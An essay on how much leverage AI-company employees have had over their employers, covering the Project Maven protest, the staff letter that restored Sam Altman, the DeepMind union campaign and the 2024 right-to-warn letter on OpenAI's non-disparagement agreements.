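AI specialists were in short supply, though estimates of their number ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Those with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2019 that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that they should "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did. Belfield adds that companies such as Google relied more on public goodwill than Palantir did, since Palantir sells mainly to large clients.

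The researchers also had a common culture, in which they went to the same few conferences and shared their work freely. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. In the worked example, the 600 signatories would each need to be about 16 percentage points more likely to leave to win without help from customers. But the survey figure covers whole careers, and a single contract would presumably drive out far fewer.

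These findings are historical, and Belfield doubted that the conditions would last. Universities were training more specialists, though he thought demand might grow fast enough to offset this. Companies might also shift from research to routine implementation, and newcomers would not have spent years at the same small conferences. He considered technology workers' legal position weak from the start, since few had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

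Belfield's explanation also has a gap. In 2018, staff at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote open letters against work for US immigration agencies. They had much the same skills and culture as the Google staff who won, but Belfield does not count their letters among the clear successes.

An appendix to his paper, which may have held up better than the main argument, treats employees, managers and the government as three players who must all agree before the existing arrangement can change. In 2019 AI researchers generally did not work on autonomous weapons, so those who objected to such work only had to withhold their agreement. By May 2026 most of the leading American companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for anything the law permits. Employees who object now have to change the existing arrangement, and managers and the government can each block them.

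### The letter that helped restore Sam Altman

The largest threat of departures came at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and Microsoft soon hired him to lead a new AI team. The following Monday, staff began signing a letter threatening to follow him unless the remaining directors resigned and Altman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

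Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the employees' letter, wrote that otherwise there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Altman was back within five days of his firing.

By the rule, this was close to an ideal case for employees. They could leave together for the same employer and boss, so they would have lost little by leaving, and their threat was believable. The company would have lost nearly all its employees. Restoring Altman did not mean giving up a contract or angering a government, so the company had very little to lose by agreeing.

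The staff also had the executives' support. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes passages in which the signatories said the leadership team had suggested that the board resign. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. But without the staff's pressure, Microsoft would have hired only a few prominent people, and OpenAI could have survived that.

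The concession was a single decision, level three on the scale, and it lasted. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how people with technology and business backgrounds replaced most of the directors who had removed Altman. One of the old board's main complaints had been that he was not open with it. The employees had used their power to defeat the people whose job was to restrain the chief executive. This is an awkward precedent for anyone hoping that employees will restrain executives themselves, because a campaign against a military contract has to overcome the executives and investors who sided with the staff in 2023.

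### What had changed by 2026

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former Google staff think their leverage has shrunk since 2018. One of them, Laura Nolan, who resigned over Project Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting, and says companies want to move money into AI that they think may replace engineers.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. An executive who believes the remaining engineers could absorb a departing colleague's work will estimate a low *L* and be more likely to refuse concessions, even if that belief is wrong. Layoffs elsewhere also reduce *p*, because an engineer who sees few vacancies is less likely to leave.

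Organising has also become harder. Belfield listed company mailing lists and internal chat rooms among the tools that made the earlier campaigns possible. According to Laura Nolan, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher said in May 2026 that many colleagues still did not know about the new Pentagon contract because Google had never clearly announced it, and that some hadn't heard of the letter opposing it, which had about a thousand signatures by then.

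Firings have made visible protest riskier. In November 2019 Google fired four employees, some of whom had protested against its dealings with US immigration authorities. Google said they had broken its data-security rules. A year later lawyers for the federal labour board accused the company of illegally firing some of the workers it had dismissed that winter. The firings over Project Nimbus followed in 2024, and those at Microsoft in 2025. When a company fires an engineer, it accepts the same loss she could have threatened by resigning, which shows her colleagues how little it fears losing them. Staff whose visas depend on their employer have even more reason to stay quiet.

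Competitors' willingness to take the same contracts may matter more than any of these factors. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's. Employees who resign in protest now have fewer companies they can join without the same objection, and angry customers have fewer alternatives. Managers can also argue that refusing would achieve nothing because the Pentagon would buy from someone else.

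After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Executives at other companies had now seen a real penalty, and their estimates of both *q* and *G* probably rose. As a result, an employee campaign that would have succeeded if only profit were at stake can fail even if just as many people sign.

Resistance may also have declined because people care less, or because those who cared most have left. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes signs that AI companies were taking on more military work with less opposition from staff, but the evidence is thin and does not show whether fear or one of these other reasons explains the decline.

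### The contest for top researchers

This does not apply equally to the most sought-after researchers. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic in 2024, leaving OpenAI with three of its 11 founders. When someone like him leaves for a competitor, the company loses his work to that competitor.

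Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, argues that the same is true of DeepMind's London office. Departures worry its human resources team so much that there have been no layoffs in years, and she suggests that AI changes too quickly for the company to train replacements in time. Her sources are current employees who support a union and a former researcher who helped to organise it. They have an interest in sounding strong, so the absence of layoffs is better evidence than their confidence.

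Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, resigned over what she saw as too little human oversight in the company's military contracts. She then publicized a clause in its employment agreement that bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now looking at amending the clause in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. If it does, one resignation and some bad publicity will have changed how the company treats its staff, while its military work continues.

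Bargaining power has therefore become more concentrated in people whom the company can identify, negotiate with privately and pay to stay. They can also leave most easily. Schulman said he was moving to Anthropic to do more hands-on work on making AI behave as intended, which he could do there without first winning an argument at OpenAI.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay, hours and working conditions, with or without a union. An employer that fires them for it may have to reinstate them and pay their lost wages. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, which is a matter of working conditions. Belfield says the walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their complaints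 out of court.

Employees who petition against a customer have much weaker protection unless they can connect the petition to their own jobs. Those who occupy an office generally lose protection whatever their cause. Executives made much the same distinction in the disputes over partner benefits and passbooks.

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to direct or discipline others. A research leader who runs a team may well be one. If so, the Act would not protect her if she stayed and spoke up, even though her departure might hurt the company more than anyone else's.

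American unions usually have to win recognition company by company, through a majority vote run by the National Labor Relations Board. Subcontracted Google workers employed by HCL America won the first such election in the technology industry in 2019, as Sum and colleagues recount. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google's parent company, is a minority union, whose members pay dues and campaign together but cannot negotiate a collective agreement. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7 percent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. A recognised union could make the employer bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but the employer could still decline to discuss which customers it serves.

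### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) is at DeepMind in London. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. The staff as a whole had not voted. The CWU and a second union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 people.

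The organisers want to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. They also want Google to restore its old pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

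Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the talks in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The concession was small. It opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the parties could extend, and delayed a legal process that might force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In that process, unions apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, as the British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* explains.

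After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google also agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect may attract staff who would never have joined the other two unions, or it may split those who would have joined them among three unions.

By 1 December, staff were expecting to vote soon in a ballot covering about 1,200 people. The unions would win if more people voted for than against, and the organisers hope more than half the office will take part.

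Winning the ballot would not give Google employees a right to negotiate over Pentagon contracts. According to Steinhorn's sources, Google's legal position is that employees may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. When the law forces an employer to recognise a union, bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* names only those three subjects.

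The demand for a right to refuse projects has a better legal footing than the demand to cancel contracts. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the union had no legal protection for the stoppage. Lord Denning suggested that the ruling might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's organisers are asking for a similar term.

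A right of refusal would also be more durable than a policy if Google agreed to write it into individual contracts. A British collective agreement is not normally binding in court unless it says so in writing, but an employee can enforce terms that become part of her own contract. A contractual right of refusal would therefore reach level five on the concession scale. It would change the calculation under the rule too, because a researcher who could refuse a project and keep her job would be much more likely to act on her objection than one who had to resign.

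## What did the Project Maven protest win, and how long did it last?

In 2018 Google employees got their company to give up a military contract and publish a policy against building AI for weapons. The contract ran out in March 2019, and Google deleted the policy in February 2025. The Next Web calls the protest a real victory and the last time Google's staff held back the company's military ambitions.

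### What Google supplied

Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get AI into military use quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so its first task was to build software that would flag vehicles, people and other objects for a human to check. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the Pentagon wanted the software to recognise up to 38 categories of object. The military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State by December.

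Google joined as a subcontractor in September 2017. It later told reporters that it was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, for use on unclassified images and for "non-offensive" purposes only. That made it sound as if Google were only supplying publicly available software, but a Google work timeline in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a team visiting an air base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers kept improving it with the military and were considering how to handle harder tasks.

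The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) explained that routing the contract through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, hid Google's part in it from the public. Neither Google nor its partner could issue a press release without the other's consent.

### From a mailing list to the AI Principles

Word of the project reached an internal mailing list at the end of February 2018. Some staff were outraged, and others thought it raised questions the company ought to discuss. Conger and Cameron broke the story in Gizmodo on 6 March, using sources who were not authorised to speak.

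Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Her critics answered in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the military could easily use it for those tasks once Google had handed it over. The letter became public on 4 April with more than 3,100 signatures, dozens of them from senior engineers, according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the text, which has two demands:

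1. Cancel the project immediately.
2. Draft, publicise and enforce a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology.

The signatories said Google should not be in the business of war. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, an argument that an executive with no moral objection to the project could accept.

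Greene held a town hall about a week later. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) relays an account in which Greene said Google was writing ethical principles, promised no further Maven work without them, and apologised for signing the contract before they existed.

Even so, by mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, one of whom complained about how the company was listening to people's concerns (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Researchers outside the company then backed the staff in an open letter, which more than 1,000 academics eventually signed. In the letter, reproduced in Casilli (2018), *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*, they repeated the demand to end the contract and also asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

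On Friday 1 June Greene told her division that Google would not renew the contract. That afternoon the organisers sent a celebratory email to more than 4,000 signatories, saying Greene had also ruled out similar Pentagon contracts. People who spoke to The Intercept understood her differently, and said Google had not committed to giving up other military AI work.

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. Alongside seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not build:

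- technology likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These were red lines, uses that a company commits in advance to refuse. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

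### Demands and results

The levels are again those of the concession scale.

| Demand | Made by | What Google did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | Staff and academics | Finished the contract and did not renew it | 3 |
| Adopt and enforce a ban on building warfare technology | Staff | Ruled out weapons and some surveillance, but kept other military work | 4 |
| Support a ban on autonomous weapons | Academics | Left it out of the principles | None |

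Google did not break the contract, and the work went on for nine more months. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that her division "honors its contracts".

In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said that another, unnamed technology company would take over and run some of the Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved this. So although Google had stopped building the AI, it was still renting computers to the project its staff had wanted it to leave.

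The approval was consistent with the principles, in which Google had said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Basic cloud computing is a very general tool. The staff had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which could cover almost anything an army uses. Google instead ruled out technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. An executive could argue that this wording allowed even Maven, since it labelled objects in video and left the rest to humans. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) found it unclear whether the principles would stop Google from taking on another project like Maven.

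### The JEDI contract

In October 2018 Google pulled out of the competition for JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it withdrew because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, as quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. It also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

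Some staff had been worried about JEDI since the spring, and *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (Nix, 2018) linked Google's withdrawal to their protest. But Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) had called Google's bid a long shot even before the protests, because rivals had more experience with the older systems that government agencies use. The principles gave Google a respectable reason to leave a contest it would probably have lost.

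Google's later conduct also suggests that the principles mattered less than the other reasons. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a $9 billion cloud contract among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google accepted its share while the principles were still in force, now that the work no longer went to a single supplier.

### Why Google gave way

Google executives expected bad press before any employee complained. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, warned colleagues in an email that the contract was "red meat to the media". She feared a story that Google was secretly building weapons, and wanted to protect the friendly image of AI the division had been promoting. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, thought the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms. In the passages The Intercept quoted, they worried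 about journalists and did not discuss their own staff.

The emails also show why Google took the risk. It would get $15 million over 18 months, but Black expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year and linked it to the Pentagon's much larger move to the cloud. Greene had told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

When Greene announced the decision, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. She added that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). So Google gave way largely out of fear for its reputation, but its employees had caused much of the damage. Their arguments about Maven reached the press, followed by their letter in April and resignations in May.

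The resignations did Google little harm. Firstpost counted at least 13 among more than 4,600 signatories. Managers were probably more worried that others would follow, because AI specialists were scarce.

The effect of the leaked emails is harder to assess. The Intercept published them on 31 May, and Greene made her announcement the next morning. But Google had already told the *New York Times* that week that its new principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry, so the leak may have settled the timing of a decision that Google was close to making. The academics' letter came after Greene had promised principles, and Google did not adopt the one demand that only the academics had made. The academics probably helped by showing that people Google might want to hire agreed with its staff.

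According to Google's emails, Amazon's cloud business also had some Maven work, and the *New York Times* report quoted in NextDraft's *Armed Force Quit* describes Amazon and Microsoft pursuing Pentagon contracts aggressively, with no pushback from their staff. Neither company faced comparable pressure to withdraw. The comparison is imperfect because reporters were also more interested in Google, whose old motto was "Don't be evil", but it fits the view that Google would have kept the contract if its employees had not protested.

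Greene said in June that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract. If so, it would have written some eventually. But Google signed without them, and Greene promised only after the staff letter to hold up further work until they were ready. The protest probably explains the timing of the AI Principles and their ban on weapons better than it explains why they exist.

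#### The people Google could agree with

The petitioners wanted Google out of the business of war altogether. Bloomberg reported that Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. The final principles drew roughly the same line as Dean, and Greene wrote that the company's leading AI researchers had helped guide them.

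This resembles the radical flank effect, with several thousand petitioners as the radicals and a few senior researchers as the moderate partner. Google needed these researchers more than it needed almost any of the petitioners. The public record does not show who wrote the wording or whether Dean bargained for it, so this comparison is an inference from the result.

In their email of 1 June, the organisers warned signatories that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process". Google later set up review teams, including one called Responsible Innovation, but these were level-two procedures under management's control.

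### The case against the protest

Work, who had founded Maven, said Google's withdrawal alarmed him. He told a conference that month that the Pentagon had chosen the "absolute least objectionable thing" for its first project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. He accepted that the software might help the US find and kill terrorists, but argued that it could also prevent attacks and stop American forces from hitting the wrong people. He also accused Google of inconsistency, saying its ventures in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

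Others made the argument more gently. Axios' *What we're reading* reports that General Mike Holmes, an Air Force commander, called dissent part of being an American but was concerned that Google's example would discourage other companies from working with the military. Jennifer Pahlka of Code for America, a non-profit that improves government technology, wrote that poor tools make a country fight badly but don't make it fight less.

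The fear about other companies proved wrong. Palantir took over Maven, and the Pentagon's investment in Palantir's version has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web. In the first half of 2026, the software reportedly supported the American war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Lawfare's review of a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson.

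If the protesters wanted to keep AI out of drone warfare, they achieved only a change of supplier. Project Maven also became more secretive. Soon after the controversy it became exempt from freedom of information requests, which has made it harder for reporters to find out what later contractors do. The protesters did much better if their aim was to avoid building the technology themselves.

Another objection is that the protest was undemocratic, because voters choose the government that sets military policy and nobody elected 4,000 engineers to have a say in it. The academics made the opposite complaint in their letter, that Google had taken on military work without any public debate, and the secrecy of the contract supports them. Google's staff also did not overrule the government, which bought the work elsewhere. The objection would be stronger if every capable company refused, because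 employees could then prevent a lawful programme that voters had, at least indirectly, approved.

### How the pledges disappeared

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its principles with a shorter set that omitted the list of four forbidden uses, VentureBeat reported. The list had lasted just under six years and eight months.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the change in a company blog post, *Responsible AI*. He wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into something billions of people used, and that international bodies and democratic governments had since published their own frameworks for using it safely. He also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies should work with them to support national security. He said Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks,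 and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Of these arguments, only the one about competition explains why Google had to drop its ban on weapons. A company can follow a government's framework for managing risk and still refuse to build weapons. Olson points out in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* that Hassabis had signed a pledge in 2018 not to work on autonomous weapons.

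Google also faced political pressure. Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier, although Google said the changes had long been in development. Manson told The Wire China that the US military and Congress had deliberately tried to present military work as the patriotic position for technology companies. William Fitzgerald, a former Google employee who co-organised the Maven protests, told Olson that the company had for years been under intense pressure to pick up military contracts, and he now sees 2018 as "an anomaly".

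According to Common Dreams, Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that Google had dropped its commitment without input from its staff or the public. By then Google had closed many of the internal forums where the Maven protest had started. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose.

### What might have lasted

A policy can affect what a company does even if nobody can enforce it. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) doubts how closely Google followed its principles, but says workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project. An employee who could point to a published rule didn't have to win the moral argument again for each contract by persuading a reviewer that its risks outweighed its benefits, probably while the sales team argued the opposite.

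The principles were weak because Google could rewrite them immediately and on its own. It had reserved the right to do so in the 2018 post, which promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The staff had asked for a policy that Google would enforce, but not for any control over how it could be changed. They might have won some in June 2018, when the company was eager to end the dispute.

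Employees could have made the modest request that Google promise to publish any change to its red lines six months in advance and consult them on it. Google could have broken that promise too, but staff and the press would have had an obvious breach to object to. Instead, they learned about the new principles after the old ones were gone.

Notice helps only if someone is ready to act on it. The 2018 petitioners had organised around one contract, and most had little reason to stay organised once it was ending. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years applying the principles at Google Cloud, had left the company by the time they disappeared. A policy needs people inside the company whose job is to defend it and who are protected from managers who want it gone.

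Stronger protection would give someone outside management a legal right. The contractual right of refusal that DeepMind's organisers want would survive a change to the company's website. Human Rights Watch and Olson both want legislation instead. Olson's would require human oversight of all military AI, ban weapons that select targets without human approval, and let outsiders audit the systems. A law would also bind Google's competitors, which would remove the argument that someone else will take the contract. But the American government would have to pass the law, and it is also the customer that wanted the restrictions lifted.

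## What did the right-to-warn letter change?

In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies for the freedom to warn the public about the risks of AI without punishment. This was a much smaller request than that of the Maven petitioners, who wanted Google to give up a customer. OpenAI had dropped its harshest restriction on speaking out twelve days earlier, after one man refused to sign a contract and a reporter found out why. The companies granted little more after the letter appeared, but lawmakers took up more of what it asked for.

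### An agreement that staff could not mention

Much of the pay at OpenAI came as equity, a claim on the company's future profits. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to own it, and employers rarely try to take it back after that. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called OpenAI's threat to do so "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Vox's reporting, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes a lifelong ban that people could break merely by admitting it existed. Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity within 60 days. Because of the secrecy, people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to. More than 500 may have signed, according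 to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

Daniel Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than people. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI later was worth more than the equity, which was about 85 percent of their net worth. Journalists put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 11 May he mentioned the refusal in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and OpenAI retreated within two weeks:

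- On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours.
- On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it.
- On 22 May Vox published leaked documents, including one from April 2023 with Altman's signature, that suggested he had. Executives answered staff questions about the contract the same day, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes.
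- On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

#### How much of a release was it?

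OpenAI's emails to former staff varied. It told some that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. It released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the ban on criticism, but he noticed that he was still bound to keep the ban secret, so he asked for permission before saying he was free to speak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these accounts in *OpenAI #8* in June 2024 and objected that a company that doesn't intend to enforce a contract can change its mind.

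On the concession scale, a line about intentions is a statement (level one). Removing the clause from the standard paperwork is a standing policy (level four), though OpenAI could put it back. A release that a former employee could produce in court comes close to level five. However, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that both sides had to sign any change to her agreement, so an email from one side might not count as a release.

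Piper was confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. About half a dozen former employees she knew confirmed their release. People who had left before 2019 did not always get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, including the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On 31 July OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees and had sent a second message about this that month.

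Former employees used this freedom. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and one, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the old contract, Markov would have risked his equity by saying this, though he was not a neutral witness because he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor.

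#### Why OpenAI gave in so fast

This was an easy case under the rule for bargaining power. Yielding did not require OpenAI to give up a product or contract, and it angered no government. Refusing could have done the company serious harm, because every employee with equity would one day be a former employee. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's long-term safety team, had also resigned that week.

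Kokotajlo's refusal started the sequence, but he had already left OpenAI when it gave in. Publicity was the main pressure on the company, though the leaked documents and angry staff also contributed. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo quoted by Windows Central that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier, around when Kokotajlo was leaving. OpenAI may therefore have meant to fix the contract anyway. But a quiet correction would probably have covered only future leavers, and hundreds of people would have kept believing they had to stay silent.

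### The four principles

On 4 June the group published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Eight had left their companies. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

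The signatories argued that AI companies know things about their systems' dangers that governments and the public do not, and have financial reasons to keep quiet. They asked the companies to commit to four principles.

1. **No ban on criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements against criticising it over risks, and would not use anyone's vested equity to punish such criticism. Ordinary confidentiality would remain.
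2. **Anonymous reporting.** Current and former staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that understands the technology. The process had to be "verifiably" anonymous, so a hotline that staff simply had to trust would fall short.
3. **Open criticism.** Staff could also raise concerns about risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. **Protection as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

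The second and fourth principles depend on each other. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but said that until then staff should keep the freedom to go public. A company that wanted to protect its secrets would therefore have a reason to build such a process.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI that spring shows why the signatories wanted a safe route to the board. He said he had sent directors a memo about weak security after a serious incident, received a formal warning for it, and was later told that the memo was why the company fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, and only his account of what he was told is public.

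#### The objection to the fourth principle

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but said the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some of those secrets could be dangerous. He also argued that AI companies had let employees talk freely about catastrophic risk on the condition that they kept confidences. Product teams, in his view, would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they thought these people might publish what they heard.

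Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example answers only part of the objection, since objecting in a meeting is much less threatening than publishing what was said there. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He argued that no company's promise not to retaliate would be believable, and that people facing a grave enough danger should speak out and accept the consequences.

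Achiam's point matters for any employee who hopes to be a moderate partner. Much of her value to both sides comes from being included in internal discussions, and the company may stop including her if she has a right to publish. The signatories could answer that being included is of little use if she can do nothing when the company ignores her. Their compromise, in which the right to publish lapses once a good process exists, was more moderate than Achiam acknowledged. But the letter didn't specify who would decide whether a process is adequate.

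### What the companies did

OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google did not comment. The table compares the letter's principles with the companies' later conduct. It includes Anthropic because the signatories addressed all advanced AI companies.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
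| 1. No ban on criticism | Adopted in May 2024, except for mutual agreements | Adopted from June 2024 | Not adopted |
| 2. Anonymous reporting | Partly adopted: a company hotline | Partly adopted: a company hotline | Not adopted in any published policy |
| 3. Open criticism | Partly adopted: a published policy against retaliation | Partly adopted: contracts cannot block safety reports | Partly adopted: some public assurance about safety reports |
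| 4. Protection as a last resort | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |

Most of the changes listed as adoptions happened before the letter was published on 4 June. OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May, and it told senators that its anonymous "Integrity Line" had opened in March. In the argument that followed the letter, Askell said Anthropic already had a hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

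The letter's effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in July 2024 that it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements since 1 June, and that people who had signed could say so. The change began three days before the letter but a week after OpenAI's retreat, and Anthropic made it public only after people began asking about its own contracts. The scandal at OpenAI probably did more than the letter to cause the change.

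OpenAI's publication of its "Raising Concerns" policy in October 2024 is the best candidate for a concession to the letter itself. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. OpenAI said it had long had the policy, so the concession was publishing it. Senators had also been asking about the policy since July. AIWI doubts that the protections are legally binding and says it is unclear how independent investigators are of the company's lawyers and executives. The policy is an internal procedure, level two on the scale, though publishing it makes breaches easier for outsiders to notice.

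When OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, it was still the only major AI company to have published such a policy in full. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. The *AI Safety Index*, a regular assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its contracts cannot block safety reports. OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got nothing.

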